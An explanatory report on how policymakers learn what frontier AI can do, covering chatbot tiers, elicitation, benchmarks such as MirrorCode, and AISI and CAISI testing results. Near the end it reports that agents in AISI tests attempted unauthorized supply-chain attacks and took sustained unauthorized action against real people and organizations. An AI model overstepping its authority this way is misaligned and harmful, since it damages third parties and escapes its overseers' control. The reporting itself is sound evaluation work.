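# How Policymakers Learn What Frontier AI Can Do

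## What a chatbot shows its user and what it leaves out

Governments make many decisions that depend on what artificial intelligence (AI) can do. For example, a defense ministry has to judge whether attackers can use AI to break into its networks, and a labor ministry which jobs software might soon take over. Both need capability evidence, which is evidence of what an AI model can do, as distinct from how safe it is or how many people use it. AI companies and specialist testers produce most of this evidence, and it reaches people in government through a few regular channels.

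Politicians can also learn about AI from the chatbot on their phone, which is free and answers at once. But someone who uses it only for small everyday jobs can easily come away with the stagnation impression, the belief that AI has stopped improving much. Separating several things that people tend to lump together helps explain why the chatbot is a poor guide to the strongest AI.

### Models, products and agents

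A model is the part of an AI system that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. It is a computer program that learned to do this from a vast number of examples instead of following rules that programmers wrote. A chatbot is a product that a company builds around one or more models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research for governments, gives the example of OpenAI's ChatGPT, a product that combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, web access and connections to other software, whereas GPT-5 is a model.

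Which model answers a ChatGPT user depends on the user's plan, settings and the date. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* report that GPT-6 arrived in ChatGPT on October 7, 2026, when most paying subscribers got GPT-6 Sol. People on the free plan and the entry-level Go plan got GPT-6 Luna, starting a day later. Luna is the light model of the family, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes the previous generation's Luna as the company's fastest and cheapest model. The strongest version, GPT-6 Astra, was available through a "Pro" setting. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported that using Astra in the ordinary chat window cost $100 a month or more, and that the cheaper of the plans it described allowed 50 messages a week. By late November OpenAI had moved its subscribers to GPT-6.2. Schock's *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (2026) noted that free users would have to wait and that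 OpenAI had given no date.

An agent is a model that uses tools to work through many steps on its own toward a goal the user sets. Its tools may include a web browser, a memory and a computer it can operate, and developers call the software that connects these to the model "scaffolding". In September 2026 OpenAI began to offer agents called dots, which run on GPT-6 Astra. Each dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working on a task between conversations. At launch OpenAI did not offer dots to Pro subscribers in the United Kingdom, Switzerland or the European Economic Area, so a British or French legislator who paid for that plan could not try one.

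Other models reach the public late or never. A company may use a new model internally, which is known as internal deployment, or open it to selected customers first. Bengio and colleagues write that outsiders, including policymakers, know especially little about the models that companies use internally. Governments sometimes affect the timing of a release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly in July only after a staggered rollout that the US government had requested, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whether or not the public can use it.

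### How testers find out what a model can do

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. It may be as simple as an exam with an answer key, or it may take specialists days of work with a single model. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks that testers use to score and compare models. Because the tasks stay the same, testers can see whether one model improves on the last.

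Benchmark scores can make a model look more capable than it is. One cause is data contamination, where the test questions were in the model's training data and it can repeat memorized answers. Bengio and colleagues write that automated laboratory tests also often overstate how useful a system will be in practice. They mention an agent that wrote working code, which still needed considerable human work on documentation, formatting and quality before anyone could use it in a real project. They call this difference between test results and everyday performance the "evaluation gap".

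Careless testing causes the opposite error. The same model may fail a task when a tester asks once and succeed when the tester gives it better instructions or a calculator. Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, lists the main techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*:

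- prompts that push the model to plan or to split up the task
- outside tools, such as a command line or the internet
- several attempts, of which the tester keeps the best
- scaffolding that guides the model through repeated rounds of work
- several copies of the model that criticize one another's answers

AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more computing power in training would have. A tester who skips them will underestimate the model and what a skilled attacker could get out of it. Negative results are also hard to trust, because a model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found the right way to ask.

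### A speech and a software project

Suppose an official has a speech to give tomorrow and asks ChatGPT, on a free account, to tidy the draft. Luna returns a cleaner version in moments. The same account also offers web search, data analysis and a "Think" option for harder questions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, but few people would bother with them for a speech. The official makes one request, accepts the first answer and judges it by eye, so there is almost no elicitation.

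Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, developed MirrorCode, a benchmark of hard programming tasks. In each task, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The new program must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the model never sees while it works. The testers cut off internet access so the model cannot look up the original.

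Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The run took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks to do the same. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed only on a niche command for date annotations. On one of the largest tasks, a model worked for 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. Many other benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task, which is little for work that would take a person weeks.

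The two users come away with very different knowledge.

| | The official with a free chatbot | The tester with MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Learns | How fluent the model is; whether it keeps the speaker's tone and facts; how fast it answers | Whether a model can finish a long, exactly specified programming job alone; what that costs; which jobs are still too hard |
| Cannot learn | What larger models do; what any model does with tools and many hours; whether AI has improved since the first model that could tidy a speech well | How far memorized code helped; how the model copes when nobody can specify or check the right answer; what unreleased models can do |

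The MirrorCode programs are open source, so the models had probably seen some of them in training, and Epoch AI checked whether memorized code explained the scores. Its screen for memorization was mildly reassuring, since models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorization does not dominate the scores, though it cannot rule out some contribution. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Opus 4.7 ranked first with 56 percent and that every model failed the most complex tasks. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so that figure is a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026.

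It is harder to know whether success on such a task carries over to ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models tried on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two that led Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The same METR update found that AI was still improving exponentially on some kinds of task. A policymaker who knew only the gotree result could overrate current AI, and one who knew only the tidied speech would underrate it, probably by a wide margin.

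### Policymakers and the channels that reach them

"Policymakers" covers people in very different positions. Ministers run departments and can ask civil servants or security agencies for a briefing on almost anything, but they have many other responsibilities and may have half an hour for AI. Legislators vote on laws and question ministers. Most have no department and depend on a small staff to read long documents and summarize them in a page or two. Agency officials may work on AI full time for years, and some have technical training, but they rarely make the final decision.

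Policymakers' access to test results varies as much as their time does. AISI has tested more than 30 leading models since it was founded in November 2023. It explains in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that until that publication it had shared results mainly inside government and with AI companies. So for roughly two years, British ministers could draw on test results that ordinary members of Parliament mostly could not see.

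Policymakers get evidence about AI capabilities through several channels. Government testing institutes examine models directly. Besides AISI, the main one is the US Commerce Department's testing center, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and changed its name again in autumn 2026, when its abbreviation became CAISSI. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs under a mandate from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, summarizes published research, with short Key Updates between full editions. Independent research organizations such as METR and Epoch AI run their own tests and publish the trends. Some laws require developers to publish or file transparency reports, which describe a model, its tests and its risks, and to notify an authority of critical safety incidents. Experts and company executives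 testify at hearings, and some legislatures employ their own experts. Companies, testers and security agencies also give closed briefings, and some organizations demonstrate models live in lawmakers' offices.

No single channel gives a full picture of what AI can do. Bengio and colleagues describe a patchwork of benchmarks and sources, with no comprehensive and continuously updated account, and they count their own report as another static snapshot.

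### Five questions to ask of any channel

A busy reader cannot check the tests behind a briefing but can ask how it was produced. Five questions cover most of what the reader needs to ask.

1. What has the source itself seen? Someone who has run a model for a week knows more about it than someone who has read the developer's description, and neither may know what the developer's own staff are using.
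2. Who may hear it? A finding that stays inside one ministry cannot inform a vote in the legislature.
3. How old is it on arrival? AI companies now replace their leading models within months, so an accurate report may describe a model that its own developer has already overtaken.
4. Who chose what to show? Whoever grants access to a model, picks the tasks or edits the text can shape the conclusion without stating anything false.
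5. Could it have reported a slowdown if there had been one? Evidence that would look equally impressive whether or not AI was improving cannot tell a policymaker which is the case.

In November 2026, METR, an outside evaluator, published a summary of the tests it ran on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 before release (METR 2026). METR used the model through a programming interface, which lets outsiders run a model without holding a copy of it. It also received answers to a questionnaire and interviewed an Anthropic researcher. This gave METR much closer access than any chatbot user has, but METR itself directs readers to a later assessment for which it had far more internal information.

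The summary is public, so any legislative aide can read it. The later assessment is also public, but Newsroom America described it as heavily redacted, so its readers do not see everything METR saw.

METR's observations date from September 23, and the summary appeared 47 days later, on November 9. By then METR had gathered the material for its fuller assessment, so it could already call its own findings out of date. A legislator who waits for a staff memo would face a longer delay.

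Anthropic decided what access and information to give METR. Anthropic did not pay METR, which removes one pressure on the testers. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text, which is also part of Anthropic's document on the model. METR states all this in a note at the top, but a reader still cannot tell what, if anything, Anthropic changed.

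On whether progress has slowed, METR judged the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks whose results testers can verify, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR compared the model with an older one, so a lack of improvement would have been apparent. A live demonstration of one impressive feat doesn't show the audience whether anything has changed unless the presenter also runs last year's model on the same task.

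## The argument that personal use misleads policymakers

Several writers and campaigners who worry about advanced AI argue that everyday chatbots give politicians a false picture of it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Many policymakers know AI mainly from their own use and from the news.
2. Everyday tasks no longer separate a good model from a better one.
3. People who judge AI by such tasks conclude that progress has stalled.
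4. That belief changes what governments decide.

The evidence is good on everyday tasks, fair on what lawmakers know and weak on decisions.

### What lawmakers know about AI

The most detailed account comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, or AI that surpasses human capabilities. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with UK parliamentarians, briefed more than 70 of them between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) estimated that 80 to 85 percent were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most of those had done little more than occasionally ask ChatGPT for something basic, such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly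 more, but she found it relatively common to hear views like that of one staffer, who told her ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!"

She blames a lack of time more than a lack of interest. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom mainly handle constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four, and some peers have none, so hardly any office can spare someone to study AI.

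By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), she reports that many of the people she briefed were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs a model to deceive its users or resist shutdown. She also quotes a US advocate who, in April 2025, met the director of a congressional district office who wanted help explaining what a data center is. She gives no new estimate of how many lawmakers were unfamiliar with AI, so the figure of 80 to 85 percent covers only the people she met up to May 2025.

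These are a campaigner's impressions. García Martínez asked the people she briefed to back a statement that cites the risk of human extinction from AI, and more than 100 parliamentarians have backed it. ControlAI benefits if lawmakers appear uninformed before a briefing and persuaded after it. The sample also isn't random, because she first looked for parliamentarians with an interest in AI and later wrote to others without an introduction. People who accept a 45-minute briefing may be more curious than their colleagues, in which case the rest of Parliament knows even less. But those who already knew the subject well may have seen no need for a briefing.

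Surveys and spending records cover more people, but they measure use rather than knowledge. The firm Penta Group surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, and 27 percent said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025 (Hawkins 2026, *AI use surges among policymakers*). That put AI level with experts and web searches as a source. In the House of Representatives, which has 435 voting members, 44 Democratic and 27 Republican offices had bought ChatGPT, according to Quartz (2026). The count leaves out free accounts, AI features inside other software and most Senate spending, so actual use is wider.

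A representative of POPVOX Foundation, which trains legislative staff, told AEI, a Washington think tank, that some offices have fully adopted AI tools and others have banned them. Raby, who builds AI tools on Capitol Hill and teaches staff to use them, told the Washington Examiner that many of the bans are based on misunderstandings of the technology.

Congressional aides probably write many of the prompts. Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?* analyzed the text of the Congressional Record and of bills, and found that AI use spreads largely as staff move between offices. In August 2026 an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer, time stamp included, into the public record of a defense bill. "Most staff use it," Luna wrote, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), adding that she preferred Grok and her staffer liked Claude.

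In 2025 the magazine New Scientist used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. But these small requests didn't leave him thinking that AI was trivial, because he had other sources. At the Munich Security Conference that year he cited the International AI Safety Report and warned that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. The argument therefore fits ordinary legislators and their aides better than it fits a minister whose own department runs a testing institute.

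### Why a better model can look the same

Many everyday requests have something close to a best answer. Once a model can give that answer, a more capable model can't improve on it, and the maker can only make the model faster, cheaper or more pleasant to use. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *GPT-5*) argues that intelligence no longer limits how well the quick models serve many of their users. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the underlying models were "still getting better at a rapid rate" but that chatbots were "not going to get much better". In *Is AI hitting a wall?*, the Financial Times journalists Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025) took this as an admission of limits. Mowshowitz thinks Altman meant only that casual chat has little room left for improvement.

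Testers run into the same problem with old benchmarks and call it saturation. On MMLU, a general knowledge exam for AI, GPT-3 scored 44 percent and GPT-4 scored 86 percent. No later model could gain another 42 points, because only 14 were left. Tidying a speech is a single task that earlier models already do well, so it shows little of how much later models have improved.

Scores on harder tests could still rise. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collected scores for earlier OpenAI models and for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

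| Test | Earlier model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | GPT-4: 86% | A few points more |
| HumanEval, short programming exercises | GPT-4: 67% | 93.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real-world coding problems | GPT-4 Turbo: 2.8% | 65% |
| A set of difficult math problems | GPT-4o: 9.3% | Nearly 97% (GPT-5 Pro, without tools) |
| METR's time horizon | GPT-4: 5 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |

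A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a stated success rate, here 50 percent. METR put GPT-3's horizon at nine seconds. The horizon grew about 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The second increase was smaller but took 29 months instead of 34, so the doubling time fell from about 6.7 months to about 6.1.

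Few users noticed how much GPT-5 improved on GPT-4, partly because they were comparing it with models only a few months old. OpenAI had released GPT-4o, o1 and o3 in between, and its competitors had also released strong models. Someone who went straight from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5 would have seen a large change. The biggest gains also came in programming and mathematics, where people outside those fields can't easily judge the answers. "GPT-5" covered several models, including a quick one and slower "Thinking" and "Pro" versions, and Mowshowitz argues that people judged them all by the quick one.

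Still, some of the disappointment came from careful testers. Sayash Kapoor and his team at Princeton tested leading models on scientific research, web tasks, coding and customer service. GPT-5 consistently ranked in the middle, though it was cheaper and much faster than its rivals. Critics correctly described GPT-5 as a modest step beyond the other models of that summer, but they were wrong to infer from this that progress over several years had stalled.

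### How Washington read GPT-5

Altman had promised that GPT-5 would give even free users the equivalent of PhD-level intelligence, but Axios (2025) reported that it landed "with a thud despite strong benchmark scores". Users posted a map of the United States that it had mislabeled. They also ran into tight usage limits and a faulty router, the software that decides which model answers a question. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* that OpenAI had withdrawn the older GPT-4o but restored it after users objected to GPT-5's colder manner.

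Most of these complaints were about the product and its launch, but much of the press used them to judge the whole field. The New Yorker asked "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, an opinion piece in Bloomberg Government, which covers the US government, treated the rollout as a sign of a plateau in AI progress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

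Within days, according to the AI safety advocate Dave Kasten, "tons of people who barely use AI" in Washington were asking him what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure". Kasten did not think it was one. This is one advocate's report, but it complicates the argument that personal use misleads policymakers. The people he described had hardly used the model, so their own use can't have disappointed them, and they had probably picked up the verdict from the press and colleagues. The impression that AI has stagnated can therefore spread through the news among people with no experience of a model, and simply persuading officials to use chatbots more would not have protected them from it.

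Critics took statements by two officials as evidence of the belief. On August 9, two days after GPT-5 came out, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". He was referring to predictions that one leading model would start improving itself and leave the others behind. Instead, he wrote, the leading models were clustering around similar benchmark scores and overtaking one another with each release. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes the rest of Sacks's case: low-cost open models, startups that would build specialized products on top of general ones, and a continuing need for people to direct and check the work. Sacks called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself". Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, wrote soon afterwards that the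 notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong".

Neither claimed that AI had stopped improving. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) quotes the caveat in Sacks's post, "None of this is to gainsay the progress", after which he noted strong improvement. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that he also said the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". He doubted a sudden takeoff, which is consistent with accepting every number in the table above. His first piece of evidence was benchmark scores, so disappointing personal use of a chatbot doesn't explain his view.

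Other politicians did not draw this conclusion. In January 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, speaking for the UK government in the House of Lords, said that AISI had reported a sharp rise in AI capabilities over the previous 18 months and thought continued growth almost certain (Hansard, 2026). Those 18 months included the launch of GPT-5. A week later a government whip, Lord Leong, told the Lords that some experts believe AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026). In the United States, some legislators had for years erred, if at all, by overestimating AI. Vandenbroeck's examples include Senator Richard Blumenthal, who said in September 2024 that AGI was "here and now" and cited predictions of one to three years.

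The mood in the White House changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic gave a small group of companies a preview of its model Claude Mythos. The model was so good at finding ways to exploit software flaws that the government saw a national security risk. By May, officials were discussing a formal government review of new models before release, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* credits Krishnan, who had declared imminent AGI disproved less than a year earlier, with helping to broker those deals. Only about 50 companies had access to Mythos at that point, so nobody could try it in an ordinary chat window.

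At a House subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026, each lawmaker also raised concerns about AI, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office. Several of those concerns, such as federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, had little to do with how fast AI was improving.

### Whether the belief changed any decision

The best candidate for a policy decision influenced by talk of a slowdown concerns the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for AI developers in China. The US government had restricted its sale, but soon after Sacks's post, President Trump struck a deal that let Nvidia sell it there again. Heikkilä and colleagues wrote that suspicions of a slowdown were "already starting to feed into US trade and tech policy". They quoted Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, who thought the administration had probably become more eager to help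 other countries adopt American AI because it had changed its view of how likely a sudden takeoff was. Obsolete also counted the H20 decision among the consequences of the mistaken story about GPT-5.

But the order of events counts against this. Nvidia announced in mid-July, more than three weeks before GPT-5 came out, that the government had promised to license H20 sales. The final deal gave the government 15 percent of the revenue, a motive unrelated to forecasts of AI progress. The White House also published its AI Action Plan before GPT-5's release, on July 23, according to the newsletter of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Mowshowitz thinks Washington's loss of interest in AGI was a serious error, but he rejects the claim that GPT-5 caused these policies. "Causation doesn't run backwards in time," he wrote. He pointed out that the administration had already struck a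 chip deal with the United Arab Emirates and already treated the AI race as a contest for market share.

Earlier decisions support the same conclusion. Trump revoked the previous administration's order on safety testing on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, and in February Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris. In June, Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws when Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described decision-makers as starting to take advanced AI seriously. An official can oppose regulation precisely because they believe AI is advancing quickly, for instance out of fear that China will get ahead.

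Sacks did something like this in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that beat some leading American ones on popular rankings at a much lower cost. He used the strength of this rival to argue against regulation, and Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) called his prescription the one "he's championed for years". In 2025 he had drawn the same conclusion from the absence of a runaway leader, so it probably didn't rest on a belief that AI was slowing down.

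None of these accounts names a bill or budget whose sponsors justified it by citing a slowdown in AI. The belief that AI had slowed may still have affected policy without leaving a record. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that preparing for powerful AI would come to seem less urgent, and hearings that nobody scheduled or briefings that nobody requested are hard to trace. The Mythos episode does show that beliefs about capabilities can change policy, since an administration that had scrapped safety testing reconsidered once it thought a particular model was dangerous. But that is evidence about the effect of alarm, and the accounts above include no official who relied on a chatbot, thought AI had stalled and therefore turned down a measure. Such a case would support the argument better.

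### What personal use is good evidence for

Defenders of personal use can reply that it shows people whether AI is useful, which benchmarks measure badly. Someone who works with a chatbot every week learns whether it invents facts, whether it follows instructions and how much checking its work needs. Automated tests often miss such things, which is the "evaluation gap" that Bengio and colleagues describe. Sacks made the user's case in August 2025, writing that models need context and heavy prompting and that someone must verify the output. Some critics go further and say that the experts who brief governments exaggerate.

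Much of this is right. A minister deciding whether tax officials should use a chatbot will learn more from a month's trial in a tax office than from any coding score. Hong used the same kind of evidence, gathered more carefully, to find that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

Even so, users can misjudge how useful AI is in their own work. Obsolete cites a METR experiment suggesting that AI tools can slow programmers down even when the programmers think the tools are helping. A politician may likewise be wrong about whether ChatGPT saves time on speeches.

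How reliable a model needs to be also depends on who is using it. No tax office would accept a model that succeeds at a task once in 20 tries. That rate may be enough for a criminal who wants to break into a computer network and can see at once whether an attempt has worked. If the tries are independent, 100 of them give a better than 99 percent chance of at least one success. An official who finds a model too unreliable for office work has therefore learned little about how dangerous it might be in other hands.

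Personal use is weakest as a guide to future capabilities. Sacks's description of models as needing constant supervision was fair for August 2025, but it was no basis for predicting how much supervision they would need a year later. Officials who want to judge the trend for themselves would have to use AI differently. They could save a few tasks from their own work that the current model fails and try them on each new model, using its strongest version with its tools switched on.

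## Government testing institutes and the evidence they produce

Government testing institutes do on a larger scale what an official does by trying the same tasks on every new model. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, use much harder tasks and have specialists to run them, and developers sometimes let the institutes test models that the public can't use.

### How an institute gets to test a model

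Most leading models are closed, meaning they stay on the developer's servers and outsiders can only send them requests. A government that wants to test one before release therefore needs the developer's cooperation. AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. Late that year, it and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

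In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the new agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

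Safeguards matter to testers because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. Some safeguards are filters that block requests or replies, and others are refusals trained into the model itself. For its capability tests, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used versions of three American models with the filters off but the trained refusals in place. Someone who also removed the refusals might get more from the same models.

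Governments can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, because anyone can download and run them. CAISI downloaded several Chinese models from a public website and tested them on its own servers, and the developers had no say in the tests.

A single test before release is not enough. In 2024, AISI gave several reasons for testing a model again later. For example, the developer may connect it to new tools, or outside researchers may find a better way to get results from it.

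### What AISI had measured by the end of 2025

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on December 18, 2025, draws on two years of testing. It covers models released between 2022 and October 2025, so even the newest were about two months old at publication. Its capability results show how fast the best models improved but don't name the models or the companies that made them.

For biology and chemistry, AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Human experts, mostly people with PhDs in relevant subjects, scored 38 percent in biology and 48 percent in chemistry. In biology, models went from about 40 percent below the experts' score in 2022 to above it in early 2024. By 2025 the best model's score was 60 percent higher than the experts', or about 61 percent. On questions about what to do when an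 experiment goes wrong, the experts scored 44 percent and the best models scored almost 90 percent higher, or a little over 80 percent.

A model that answers questions well may not be useful in a laboratory, so AISI also asked models to write protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Other AI models graded the protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 meant that something essential was missing. AISI then checked some of the protocols in a laboratory. Models first wrote workable protocols in late 2024.

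AISI also ran trials with people. In one, non-experts tried to write a protocol for viral recovery, a virology procedure. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with those who had only the internet (uncertainty range 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. For instance, if 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, about 54 percent of the model group would have.

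Those people produced a plan but did not have to carry it out. In AISI's internal laboratory studies, novices with a model's help could succeed at hard practical tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. But the participants who used it most may also have been the most careful, which could explain their success. AISI also found that models could look up the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering, but struggled to design one from start to finish. CAISI is still working out how to run trials of this kind well. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses it, the public can comment on draft guidance until February 22, 2027.

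Cyber tests are easier to score. In a "capture the flag" task, a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, so a computer can check whether it succeeded. AISI sorts these tasks by the experience a human would need. In early 2024 the best models completed just over 10 percent of apprentice-level tasks, and by late 2025 they completed 50 percent on average. AISI's glossary defines an apprentice as someone with one to three years of professional experience, though its summary of milestones puts the level at under a year. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years' experience.

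AISI also estimated how long each task would take a human expert and used METR's method to calculate a time horizon at 50 percent success. The time horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025. It doubled about every eight months, which AISI treated as an upper bound on the doubling time. In a separate set of software tasks, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from less than 5 percent in late 2023 to more than 40 percent by mid-2025.

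Models still could not carry out longer attacks. AISI had built a cyber range, a simulated network that a model must work through in stages. Of the first three stages that AISI reported on, models were improving at the easiest but mostly failed the other two. A minister who read this at Christmas 2025 could reasonably have concluded that AI could help a hacker but not replace one.

### What AISI found in 2026

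AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* within two weeks of Anthropic announcing the model on April 7, 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first scouting to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

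The attacker in this simulation starts with access to a network that nobody defends, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The model also failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. About a month later, in May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model, supplied by Anthropic, had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

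In the same post, AISI revised its estimate of how long the time horizon on cyber tasks takes to double, from eight months to 4.7. Over a year, the time horizon would grow almost threefold at the old rate and almost sixfold at the new one. The new estimate uses a stricter standard, 80 percent success, but the old estimate was eight months at either standard, so this doesn't explain the change. Some of the change comes from starting the new trend in late 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared, which leaves out the slower period before. Dropping any single model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's data on software tasks gave 4.2. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed well above even the faster trend, and AISI did not know whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend.

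AISI had reached the 4.7-month estimate internally in February. For about three months, the public estimate was nearly twice as long as the one AISI staff were using.

In July AISI turned to open-weight models, which matter because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best of them, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 a week after its release. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. No model had completed it before April.

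AISI's later posts mostly concern how models behave. In September it found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI also disclosed that agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations during one of its routine cyber tests. It later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident. Between late July and October 26, AISI devoted no blog post to scoring the cyber skills of a newer leading closed model. Someone who followed only its blog would have learned a lot about the summer's models but less about their successors.

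### CAISI and the distance between American and Chinese models

CAISI has published more about Chinese models than American ones because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. By May 2026, it had done more than 40 evaluations but published only a handful. In those it published after its renaming in 2025, American models served mainly as the comparison.

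In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 percent more. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The comparison did not measure how far behind in time DeepSeek was, which an official planning for the next year would want to know.

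CAISI supplied a figure for this when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method comes from school testing, where examiners use a class's answers to work out both how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as the pupils and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

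1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

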